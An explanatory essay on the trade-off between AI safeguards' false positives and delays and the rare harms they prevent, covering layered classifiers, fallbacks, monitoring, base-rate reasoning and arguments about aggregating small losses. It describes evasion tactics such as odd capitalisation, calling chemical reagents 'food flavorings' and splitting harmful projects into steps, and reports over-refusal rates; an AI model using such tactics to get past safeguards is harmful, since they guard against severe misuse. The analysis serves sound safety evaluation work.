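# Weighing the small, widespread side effects of AI safeguards against their targeted benefits

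## Safeguards, their intended effects and their side effects

An AI safeguard is a measure a developer adds to an AI system to prevent harm. Developers train their systems to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. The strictest safeguards aim to prevent rare and severe dangers, such as someone seeking help to make a biological weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid. A safeguard's targeted benefit is the reduction in the specific harm it is meant to prevent.

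The same measures also run on everyone else's requests. People who ask about a recipe, a blood test or a bug in their code may wait slightly longer, get a slightly worse answer or, now and then, get no answer at all. A diffuse side effect is a small drawback like these, spread over many people or many harmless requests. Developers who set a filter have to decide how much of it to accept in return for the benefit. The two are hard to compare because the filter guards against a disaster that probably would not have happened anyway, but it certainly causes a nuisance many times a day.

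### What happens to a request

Developers usually combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth". Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a picture often used to illustrate it, a row of slices of Swiss cheese in which one slice covers the holes in another. A dangerous request has to get through every slice. The picture doesn't show that a harmless request also fails if any one safeguard blocks it by mistake.

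A pharmacology student might ask a chatbot how nerve agents act on the body. The first safeguard is in the language model, the AI system that writes the answer. Its developer trained it to decline dangerous requests, which it does in ordinary prose. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in September, describes such training for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The student's question is textbook material, so a well-trained model answers it. But trained refusals are known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around the training, sometimes just by using odd capital letters.

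Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that scan requests or answers and flag the dangerous ones. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that a trick that beats one is less likely to beat the other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an early design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier scanned the request and another scanned the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allow a recipe for mustard but forbid one for mustard gas. The answer classifier couldn't see the question, and attackers exploited this by getting the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced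 this weakness with a classifier that scans the question and answer together.

Running a capable classifier on everything is expensive, so developers also split the work into two stages. A probe, which is a cheap calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this step to passing a customer on to a manager. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system for a month on production traffic (real user requests) in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers score requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the larger classifier cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe had flagged. The student's nerve-agent question may well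 be among those cleared, in which case the student would not notice the check.

OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-6 Astra is similar. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on the guarded subjects. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy, identifies which category of threat the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. For some uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that can pause an answer midway while a separate check runs. If the check finds nothing harmful, the answer resumes.

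If a request fails the last check, the simplest response is to block it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for programmers, distinguishes blocks by a classifier, which carry a machine-readable label, from refusals written by the model, which appear as normal text. Counting only the labels would therefore miss the refusals the model writes.

A fallback is gentler than a refusal because the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model that can still answer it. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files,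 search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Some categories have no fallback. For example, attempts to extract a model's private reasoning are blocked outright, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Human review is the last and slowest safeguard. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. The company may then tighten the filters on the account, restrict its access to the riskiest abilities, or suspend it. This layer works on patterns of behaviour because someone can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and may affect people who do valuable defensive work.

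### False alarms and misses

Filters make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard flags or blocks, such as a patient's question about a blood test that sets off a biology filter. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard flags or blocks. A false negative is a danger that the filter misses, as happened with the flavourings trick.

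The base rate is the share of dangerous cases among all cases, such as the share of passengers who carry a weapon. When very few do, most of a metal detector's alarms will come from harmless items such as belt buckles, even if the detector is good. The same is true of a chatbot when almost all its users mean no harm. A developer therefore cannot tell from a low false-positive rate alone what share of flagged users are innocent.

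Airport staff can turn the detector's sensitivity up and catch small blades along with every zip and coin, or turn it down and let both through. The setting they choose is the operating point. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and its developer picks the score above which the exchange counts as dangerous. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues first fixed the false-alarm rate by setting their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. For the first stage of one version, they instead set the threshold to catch the vast majority of known test attacks, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go on to the second stage. The operating point can also differ between users. OpenAI, for example, has a stricter setting for accounts that it rates as higher-risk.

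Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it partly moved the threshold and partly improved the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's rules, retrained it, and allowed many requests from what it calls the "safety margin", very probably harmless questions that the launch version had blocked out of caution.

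Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that deserved an answer, whether the refusal came from a filter or from the model's own training. OpenAI's biology tests of its models without their filters illustrate the tradeoff. GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe prompts, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrong refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1.1% to 2.2%. The prompts came from a test set, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

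### What safeguards cost people who pose no danger

A mistaken refusal deprives one person of the whole answer and affects nobody else. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, warns that harmless security work, life-science research and machine-learning work can all set off the filters. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it refuses before the model writes anything, including those its biology filter stops, so a biologist may pay for a mistaken block. The company says it does this to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the filters, and that it chose categories in which it measures few false positives. That keeps the total charged for mistaken refusals small, but it doesn't reduce the charge to a biologist who is wrongly blocked.

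When a request falls back to a weaker model, the same few people are affected, but they lose only part of what they wanted. How much they lose depends on the task. The older model may explain a symptom just as well, but Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research because so many requests in the field fall back. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model after the flagged message until the user switches back. For programmers who have set up fallbacks, the system may send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Trained caution can have a milder effect on far more people by padding answers with warnings. OpenAI tests for "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats", but users get no notice when one appears.

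Safeguards need extra computing, which affects every user a little. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the company puts the figure for their successors at about 1%. Monitoring also adds to the computing needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company monitors all the work in which outside users have the model operate tools, looking for misbehaviour by the model itself, "with significant compute cost". Delays vary more between users. Routine screening runs while the model writes, but if a request is declined before any output and falls back to a second attempt, the user has to wait through the first attempt before any text appears.

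Data retention also applies to everyone, but its effects vary greatly. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days when people use Fable 5 or its other most capable models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Most people will never notice. Organisations that cannot legally allow such storage had been able to use Claude with no retention, but the default rule effectively shuts them out of these models entirely. Anthropic has since offered eligible customers a temporary exemption for internal use, and in autumn 2026 it planned to start phasing in a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

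Loss of trust is the hardest of these side effects to measure. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards against helping to build rival frontier models were invisible to users. Anthropic later made them visible and called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on a blog. The company had originally given up openness to limit other side effects. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. But hidden safeguards can also worry people who were never flagged, because they have no way to know that they weren't.

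Averages can hide how much a safeguard's side effects harm particular people. Suppose one filter adds a tenth of a second to every answer and another refuses one harmless question in several thousand. Averaged over all requests, both effects look negligible. Nobody notices the delay, but a refusal may lose someone an afternoon's work or leave a parent without an answer about a child's medicine. Refusals also tend to affect the same people repeatedly, because each filter covers a particular subject. A virologist who is refused once is likely to be refused again.

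### Why the balance is hard to judge

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, classifiers cut the success rate of artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, a fall of about 95%. The later system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. A safeguard that cut a rare harm by 95% and flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests would seem easy to justify.

Yet the first percentage is a share of attacks, which may be few, while the second is a share of harmless requests, which are extremely numerous. Blocking a test prompt is also not the same as preventing an injury, because a real attacker might turn to another source or fail later in the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues counted every flagged request, justified or not, so the 0.05% is close to a ceiling on the false-positive rate for that traffic. Neither percentage measures how bad one wrong refusal is compared with one successful attack. People who agreed on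 all of this could still disagree about whether a great many trivial losses can ever outweigh a single grave one.

As the number of users grows, a filter that blocks the same percentages of harmless and harmful requests affects more people, both curious students and the few who mean harm. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. Models have also become more dangerous when misused. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift in biology, meaning abilities they could not get elsewhere, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false positives, but said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months.

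## Turning rates into totals, and where ratios mislead

To weigh a filter's benefit against its side effects, a developer has to express both in the same unit and count both over the same traffic. The unit can be money, hours of people's time or years of life, as long as it can be used to measure the harm from both a wrong refusal and a successful attack.

### The net effect of a safeguard

Suppose users send a system N requests in a month and a share b of them, the base rate, is dangerous. The model's training would lead it to refuse some of these N × b dangerous requests anyway. Let d be the share of dangerous requests that only the new safeguard would stop, and let H be the average harm from a dangerous request that gets through. The safeguard then prevents N × b × d × H units of harm. H can be modest even if one request would lead to an enormous catastrophe, because the average includes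 a great many requests that would cause no harm.

The other N × (1 − b) requests are harmless. If the safeguard wrongly flags a share f of them and each mistake costs the user c, the mistakes cost N × (1 − b) × f × c altogether. Every request, dangerous or not, also bears a cost k for extra delay and computing. Subtracting both costs from the benefit gives:

Net effect = N × [b × d × H − (1 − b) × f × c − k]

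The core of this formula is old. According to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce scored a prediction method by multiplying the number of correct alarms by the profit from each, subtracting the number of false alarms times the loss from each, and dividing the result by the number of cases.

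N multiplies everything in the brackets, so more traffic makes a net gain or a net loss larger but can't turn one into the other. A change in the base rate can do that, because the base rate multiplies the benefit but barely affects the costs.

The value of d depends on which requests b counts, so it is easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%, a drop of 95%. That makes d 95% only if b counts just the requests that would have got past the model. If b also includes requests the model would have refused by itself, as it did with 14% of the test prompts, d is 81.6%, the difference between the two success rates.

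If k is zero, the safeguard breaks even when b × d × H equals (1 − b) × f × c. Dividing both sides by b × d × c gives the break-even ratio:

H/c = (1 − b) × f / (b × d)

The safeguard is worth having only if one unprevented harm is at least this many times worse than one false positive. The right-hand side is also the number of harmless requests the safeguard blocks for each dangerous one it stops.

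### A worked example

Suppose 100 out of 100 million requests are dangerous, and a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 dangerous requests and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, or about 526 for each dangerous request it stops. Its developer could still truthfully report that the filter is 1,900 times as likely to stop a dangerous request as a harmless one, since 95 divided by 0.05 is 1,900. That ratio doesn't account for how few of the requests are dangerous.

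If dangerous requests become ten times rarer and the filter works as before, the reported ratio stays at 1,900, but the number of harmless requests the filter blocks for each dangerous one it stops rises to about 5,260.

| | 1 in a million dangerous | 1 in 10 million dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 10 |
| Dangerous requests stopped (average) | 95 | 9.5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 50,000 |
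| Ratio of the two rates | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Harmless blocked per dangerous stopped | about 526 | about 5,260 |

Both descriptions of the filter are correct. The 1,900 is a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a request is dangerous. Those odds start at one to a million, so a flag raises them to 1,900 to a million, or about one to 526. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds started so low that the request is still almost certainly harmless.

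A filter that blocks 526 harmless requests for each dangerous one can still be clearly worth having. Suppose each wrong refusal takes ten minutes of someone's time, so the filter uses up about 88 hours for each dangerous request it stops. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the stopped requests would have led to an attack that killed 100 people. Stopping a dangerous request then saves a hundredth of a life on average, so the filter takes about 8,770 hours of users' time, almost exactly one year, for each life it saves. Most people would readily accept that. If dangerous requests were ten times rarer, the filter would take ten years per life saved, which still looks worthwhile because a typical victim loses several decades. If they were a hundred times rarer, at one in 100 million requests, it would take a hundred years per life, which is more time than the people it saves would gain.

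These death rates are invented, and real estimates of H are very uncertain. The sum is also valid only if we may add up strangers' lost minutes and weigh them against a life, which some philosophers deny.

Small delays on every request can add up to more lost time than wrong refusals. If the filter also delays each answer by half a second, the 100 million delays add up to about 13,900 hours, while the 50,000 wrong refusals take up about 8,300, so a developer who counted only refusals would miss more than half of the lost time. With the delay per request included as k, the break-even level of harm is H = [(1 − b) × f × c + k] / (b × d), and in the example it rises from 88 hours per dangerous request to 234.

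### The base-rate fallacy

People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to believe its positive results, even when the condition is very rare. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test detects 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

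Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. In the example, a small network produces 100,000 events a day, two of them real intrusions. If the software catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, there is about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of the alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, there are 100 a day, and only about 2% of the alarms are real. Axelsson expected that everyone would ignore the alarms by then. Several detectors in published tests at the time had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than the example allowed.

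The detection rate mattered much less. When Axelsson lowered it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that were real fell only from 66% to 58%. Likewise, raising the chatbot filter's d from 95% to 100% reduces the harmless requests blocked per dangerous one from 526 to 500, while halving f reduces them to 263. Axelsson concluded that people should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to catch, not the number of events that could have set off an alarm.

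Axelsson's standard doesn't fully carry over to AI filters. It was so strict because a person had to investigate every alarm and would soon lose trust in a detector that was usually wrong. An automatic filter doesn't depend on that trust, so it can be worth running even if only one flag in 500 is right, provided that H is large enough compared with c.

Human review of flagged accounts does face Axelsson's problem. One remedy is to wait for more evidence, and *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such "waiting-time policies". Suppose that one user in a million is dangerous and each flag multiplies the odds by 1,900. After one flag the user is almost certainly innocent, but after two the odds are about 3.6 to 1 that the user is dangerous. This works only if the flags are independent, which a virologist's are not, because the same legitimate work can trigger all of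 them.

### From the break-even ratio to a threshold

Medical statisticians have worked out how to turn a judgment about the two kinds of mistake into a threshold. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, started from the probability of disease at which a patient would just opt for treatment. Someone who would have a biopsy, the removal of a tissue sample, at a 10% risk of cancer but not below it accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. That person in effect regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the threshold is 20%, the missed cancer is four times as bad, as Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) explain in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. With the threshold probability written as p, and n for the number of patients, their measure is:

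Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

This is the net-effect formula in other units. True positives divided by n correspond to b × d, false positives divided by n to (1 − b) × f, and p / (1 − p) to c/H. Multiplying the net benefit by N × H gives the net effect with k set to zero.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) illustrates net benefit with 100 men whose blood tests suggest a risk of prostate cancer. A biopsy of every man finds 25 aggressive cancers, and the other 75 biopsies are unnecessary. If doctors use a new blood marker to choose whom to biopsy, they find 22 cancers with 50 unnecessary biopsies. If finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, the net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per 100 men. For the marker it is 22 − 50/9,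 or 16.4. The marker is therefore slightly worse, although it spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy.

Doctors and patients disagree about the nine, so researchers plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. In this example, using the marker has a higher net benefit than doing a biopsy on everyone only above a threshold of about 11%. A developer could draw the same kind of curve for a biology filter and compare it with no filter and with blocking every biology question. If one option were best at every value of H/c that anyone found plausible, people could agree on it without agreeing on how bad an attack would be.

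The method also accounts for k. Vickers and colleagues ask doctors how many scans they would order to find one cancer if the scan were perfect. If the answer is 30, the burden of each scan equals 1/30 of a cancer found, and they subtract that amount from the net benefit.

Blocking a request that has probability q of being dangerous is the better choice when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × c, or equivalently when q is greater than c / (H + c), where H is the harm from a successful attack and c is the harm from a wrong refusal. If a successful attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the filter should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. A sensible filter may therefore block people who are almost certainly innocent.

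However, a classifier's score is not that probability. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on examples of which half are dangerous, and it gives a request a score of 90%. Among the training examples, that score means odds of nine to one that the request is dangerous. In live traffic where one request in a million is dangerous, the same evidence gives odds of nine to a million. A classifier can rank requests correctly and still have this problem. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten would not change their ranking, but would tell a man with a 40% risk that it was only 4%.

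The usual objection is that nobody knows the right value of H/c. Vickers and colleagues reply that a doctor couldn't use the prediction at all without some threshold. Likewise, whoever sets a filter's operating point has weighted the two mistakes against each other, knowingly or not. When Anthropic's researchers set classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, they fixed f first and didn't state that weighting. Machine-learning researchers have a tool similar to decision curves, called the cost curve, and *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* (Millard and Flach, 2025) compares the two.

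### Percentages of different things

In the worked example, 1% of the dangerous requests is one request, while 1% of the harmless requests is a million. The 95% and the 0.05% can't be compared directly because they are percentages of such different totals.

Medical reports often give the benefit as a relative change and the harm as a plain frequency. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* cites a US task force's report that screening by sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, cut the risk of death by 59% and perforated the bowel in one of 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. A reader can't weigh these figures without knowing how many people would have died without screening. If it were ten in 1,000, screening would save about six of them. If it were one in 10,000, perforations could outnumber the lives saved. Sedrakyan and Shih (2007) warn in *Improving depiction of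 benefits and harms* that such mismatched reporting tends to exaggerate one side and understate the other.

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra could be used to argue for or against the model. An admirer could write that it cut unsafe answers to the most severe prompts by 96%, from 5.7% to 0.2%, while wrong refusals rose by only 1.1 percentage points. A critic could write that wrong refusals doubled while unsafe answers to the most severe prompts fell by only 5.5 points. Choosing between the two models would still require knowing how many prompts of each kind real users send.

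A relative change also doesn't show the starting rate. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues (2007), in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, note that a 25% cut in breast cancer deaths through screening means one fewer death per 1,000 women, from four to three. They recommend using absolute risks and plain counts. Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology fallbacks on Fable 5. A cut of that size would spare 17 in every 100 requests if the starting rate were 20%, but only 17 in every 10,000 if it were 0.2%.

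Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, measured how badly readers estimate absolute risks when given only a relative one. For the study, the BBC News website showed visitors in 2019 one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild memory decline. One version said that mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and the other said that they lowered it from 19 in 100 people to nine in 100. Readers of the first version who had to estimate the higher risk (19 in 100) were typically wrong by 11 percentage points, while readers of the second typically remembered it exactly.

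Remembering a number is easier than guessing one, so some gap was inevitable. The median guesses were close, at 17 and nine. The researchers suggest that readers draw on what they already know about a topic. Few people have a similar sense of how many chatbot requests come from would-be poisoners, so their guesses about filters are likely to be worse.

### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose a million people each send 100 of the 100 million requests, in sessions of ten. The 50,000 wrongly blocked requests are 0.05% of all requests. If each one happens to a different user, they interrupt 0.5% of sessions and affect 5% of users. A developer could quote any of these three percentages, and a reader who mistook one for another would be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

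Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate of their newest system with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier one, a fall of 87%, but the two figures use different units. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, where it was the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is a share of single queries, and a long conversation has many chances to set off a filter. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the fall 32%. Compared with an intermediate design, which refused 0.036% of queries, the newest system refuses 39% more. The differences are clearer as totals. In 100 million queries, the earlier design would refuse about 73,000, the intermediate one 36,000 and the newest 50,000.

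Even a low false positive rate per request can give frequent users a substantial chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If each harmless request has a chance f of a wrong flag, independently of the others, the chance that all n requests get through is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When f is 0.05%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong flag, and someone who sends 1,000 has about a 39% chance.

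But real errors tend to fall on the same people. Suppose instead that all the errors fall on 1% of users, who have 5% of their requests wrongly blocked. The overall rate is still 0.05%. Over 1,000 requests each, 99% of users see no errors and the remaining 1% see about 50. The formula for independent errors therefore overstates how many people a filter affects and understates how many errors the most affected people face.

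Repetition helps attackers too. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. A hundred dangerous requests may come from a hundred people or from one person rephrasing the same question. In the second case, the filter might stop 95 requests and still prevent no harm, so the right value of d in the formula would be zero. Developers can limit repeated attempts by suspending accounts after repeated flags.

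Axelsson raised the same difficulty for intrusion detectors. Before anyone can say that a detector missed an attack, they have to decide how much activity counts as one attack. For a safeguard, it usually makes sense to count benefits by a person's whole attempt to cause harm, but it may make sense to count side effects by the single request, since each wrong refusal can spoil a separate piece of work.

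### The next tightening step

The average number of harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one stopped can show that a filter is worth having, but not that it has the best setting. Suppose a looser setting stops 90 of the 100 dangerous requests and blocks 10,000 harmless ones, while a stricter setting stops 95 and blocks 50,000. A developer who thinks an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal might approve the stricter setting because it blocks an average of only 526 harmless requests for each dangerous one. But compared with the looser setting, it stops only five more dangerous requests and blocks 40,000 more harmless ones, which is 8,000 for each. Measured in wrong refusals, the looser setting has a net benefit of 80,000 and the stricter one 45,000, so both are better than no filter, but the looser one is much better.

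The prostate example works in the same way. Compared with using the marker, biopsying every man finds three more cancers but adds 25 unnecessary biopsies, or about eight for each additional cancer. The overall ratio of three unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found hides this. A doctor should biopsy everyone only if they would accept at least eight or so unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer, and should otherwise use the marker.

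The requests added by tightening a filter's threshold are nearly always less suspicious than those it already caught, so each further step tends to block more harmless requests per dangerous one stopped. Someone defending a strict filter will naturally quote the average ratio across all the requests it blocks, while someone who wants to loosen it will quote the ratio for the last step. The last step's ratio is relevant to deciding where to set the threshold, and the average is relevant to deciding whether to have a filter at all.

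### Ratios built on a handful of cases

Suppose a filter detects 95% of harmful prompts and is tested on 1,000 harmless ones. If it wrongly flags two of them, the ratio of its detection rate to its false-positive rate is 475. If it flags one, the ratio is 950, and if it flags none, the ratio is infinite. Even with no wrong flags in the test, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At that rate it would block 300,000 of 100 million harmless requests.

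The same problem affects some measurements of benefit. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack several designs and counted the serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and two in 226,000 attempts on the first design that read question and answer together. The newer design's rate is about half the older one's, but if the two were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about one time in four. The final system had one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, so one more would have doubled its rate. Pooling the three newer designs, with eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, gives firmer evidence that they are an improvement.

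A developer still has to choose when the estimates are noisy. Vickers and colleagues compare the decision to catching a bus home when one route has averaged 30 minutes and another 35. A sensible passenger takes the quicker route even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Wide uncertainty matters more for deciding whether to collect more data first, especially when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

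### What ratios are good for

Ratios are most useful for comparing two filters on the same traffic, because N and b are then the same for both. If both filters stop the same number of attacks but one has half the false-positive rate, that one blocks half as many harmless requests, whatever the base rate. A filter that stops more attacks and raises fewer false alarms than another is better for every value of H and c, as long as it costs no more to run.

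When one filter stops more attacks and another flags fewer harmless requests, comparing their ratios doesn't show which is better. A filter that stops 90% of attacks and flags 0.02% of harmless requests has a ratio of 4,500, compared with 1,900 for the filter in the worked example. It isn't necessarily the better filter, because one that reacts only to the most blatant requests will usually have the highest ratio. Researchers can avoid this problem by holding one rate fixed and comparing the other, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their 0.1% setting.

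Rates and ratios also carry over to new settings better than counts do. In medicine, relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, a study protocol on how reviews report risk. Columbia Public Health's *Risk Prediction* notes that the share of a test's alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is, while the detection and false-positive rates don't, "at least in theory". A developer who launches a filter in a new country can therefore start from the old detection and false-positive rates (d and f) and look for a new base rate (b).

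In practice f can change as well, because it depends on what harmless users ask about. Cunningham and colleagues gave their older design and its first successor that same 0.1% setting in testing, but on production traffic the older design refused 0.073% of queries and the successor 0.038%, almost a twofold difference. Their lightweight probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them were set to the same overall rate. A scientist would have noticed this difference, but the overall rate did not show it.

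## Whether many small losses add up to a large one

The net-effect formula adds up the minutes that all users lose and compares the total with the harm that a filter prevents. In the worked example, the filter took about a year of users' time for each life it saved. That year was the sum of some 52,600 wrong refusals that each lost a user ten minutes, and no single user lost close to a year. Philosophers disagree about whether such a total matters in itself.

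Full aggregation is the view that small losses add up, so that enough of them outweigh any large one. Anti-aggregation is the view that we should compare people's losses one at a time, so that no number of lost minutes outweighs a death. Under limited aggregation, smaller losses add up only if each is close enough in size to the gravest loss at stake. A filter that saves lives can still be a mistake under full aggregation if it annoys enough people, but not under the other two views, at least in their simplest forms.

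### From headaches to lives

Most people believe that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) tries to show that this belief is hard to maintain. Billions of mild headaches are worse than one mildly sprained ankle. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through more serious injuries up to some terrible mutilation, which would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some finite number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

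Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either reject a step in the chain or deny that "better than" is transitive. The most likely step to reject is the one from death to a lesser harm, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. On denying transitivity, Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver can send it towards one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the legs, the legs are better than the headaches and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

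The chain must get from headaches to death in a finite number of steps. If each step up in severity were half the size of the one before, the steps would never add up to more than twice the first, however many there were. But a dozen or so familiar injuries seem to cover the whole range. So this gap in the argument helps only someone who can say which of those injuries is worse than any number of the next less severe one.

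Norcross also points out that governments already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many lives in the US each year, yet most people don't think the government has a duty to impose one. Anyone persuaded to support that limit faces the same argument for lowering it to 40, and then to 30.

Norcross then considers differences people might see between speed limits and headaches. Drivers choose to take the risk, but many of the children who die on the roads don't, and neither do people who die from breathing the exhaust. Deaths from a higher limit are very likely rather than certain, but forcing someone to play Russian roulette with 999 of 1,000 chambers loaded would be no more acceptable than shooting them. A government that sets a high limit lets people die rather than killing them, but most people would also condemn someone who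 left a baby to drown in order to deliver a headache cure on time. A developer that loosens a filter to spare its users trouble is in much the same position as the government.

These replies mostly address the differences one at a time. People who die because of a higher speed limit have usually also gained from it, and beforehand each had only a tiny chance of dying. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, made chance part of the argument. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since on average five of them would die. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day, since people who drive to a pharmacy for painkillers seem to accept a similar trade. So one death is better than five million such headaches. Someone could object that it is worse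 if all five million run the risk, because about five of them die, even though each would rather run it than have the headache.

### Losses too small to notice

Many safeguards burden each user much less than a headache would. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" that we shouldn't ignore very small effects on very many people, or very small chances. Ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may be sensible, but suppose that each of the many components in a nuclear reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If engineers ignored the chance for every component in every reactor, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

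In one of Parfit's examples, the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each used to turn a switch on a different victim's machine a thousand times a day. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects didn't count, none of the torturers would be doing anything wrong, which is absurd.

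Parfit held at the time that some cases of this kind call for an appeal to what people do together. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew that claim and held that we never need to appeal to joint effects. On that later view, each torturer's act must be wrong because of his own contribution, however thinly it is spread.

A developer who dismisses a half-second delay as unnoticeable is making the same excuse as the torturers in the example. Someone who sends 20 requests a day loses about an hour a year to that delay, and more if other services add delays of their own.

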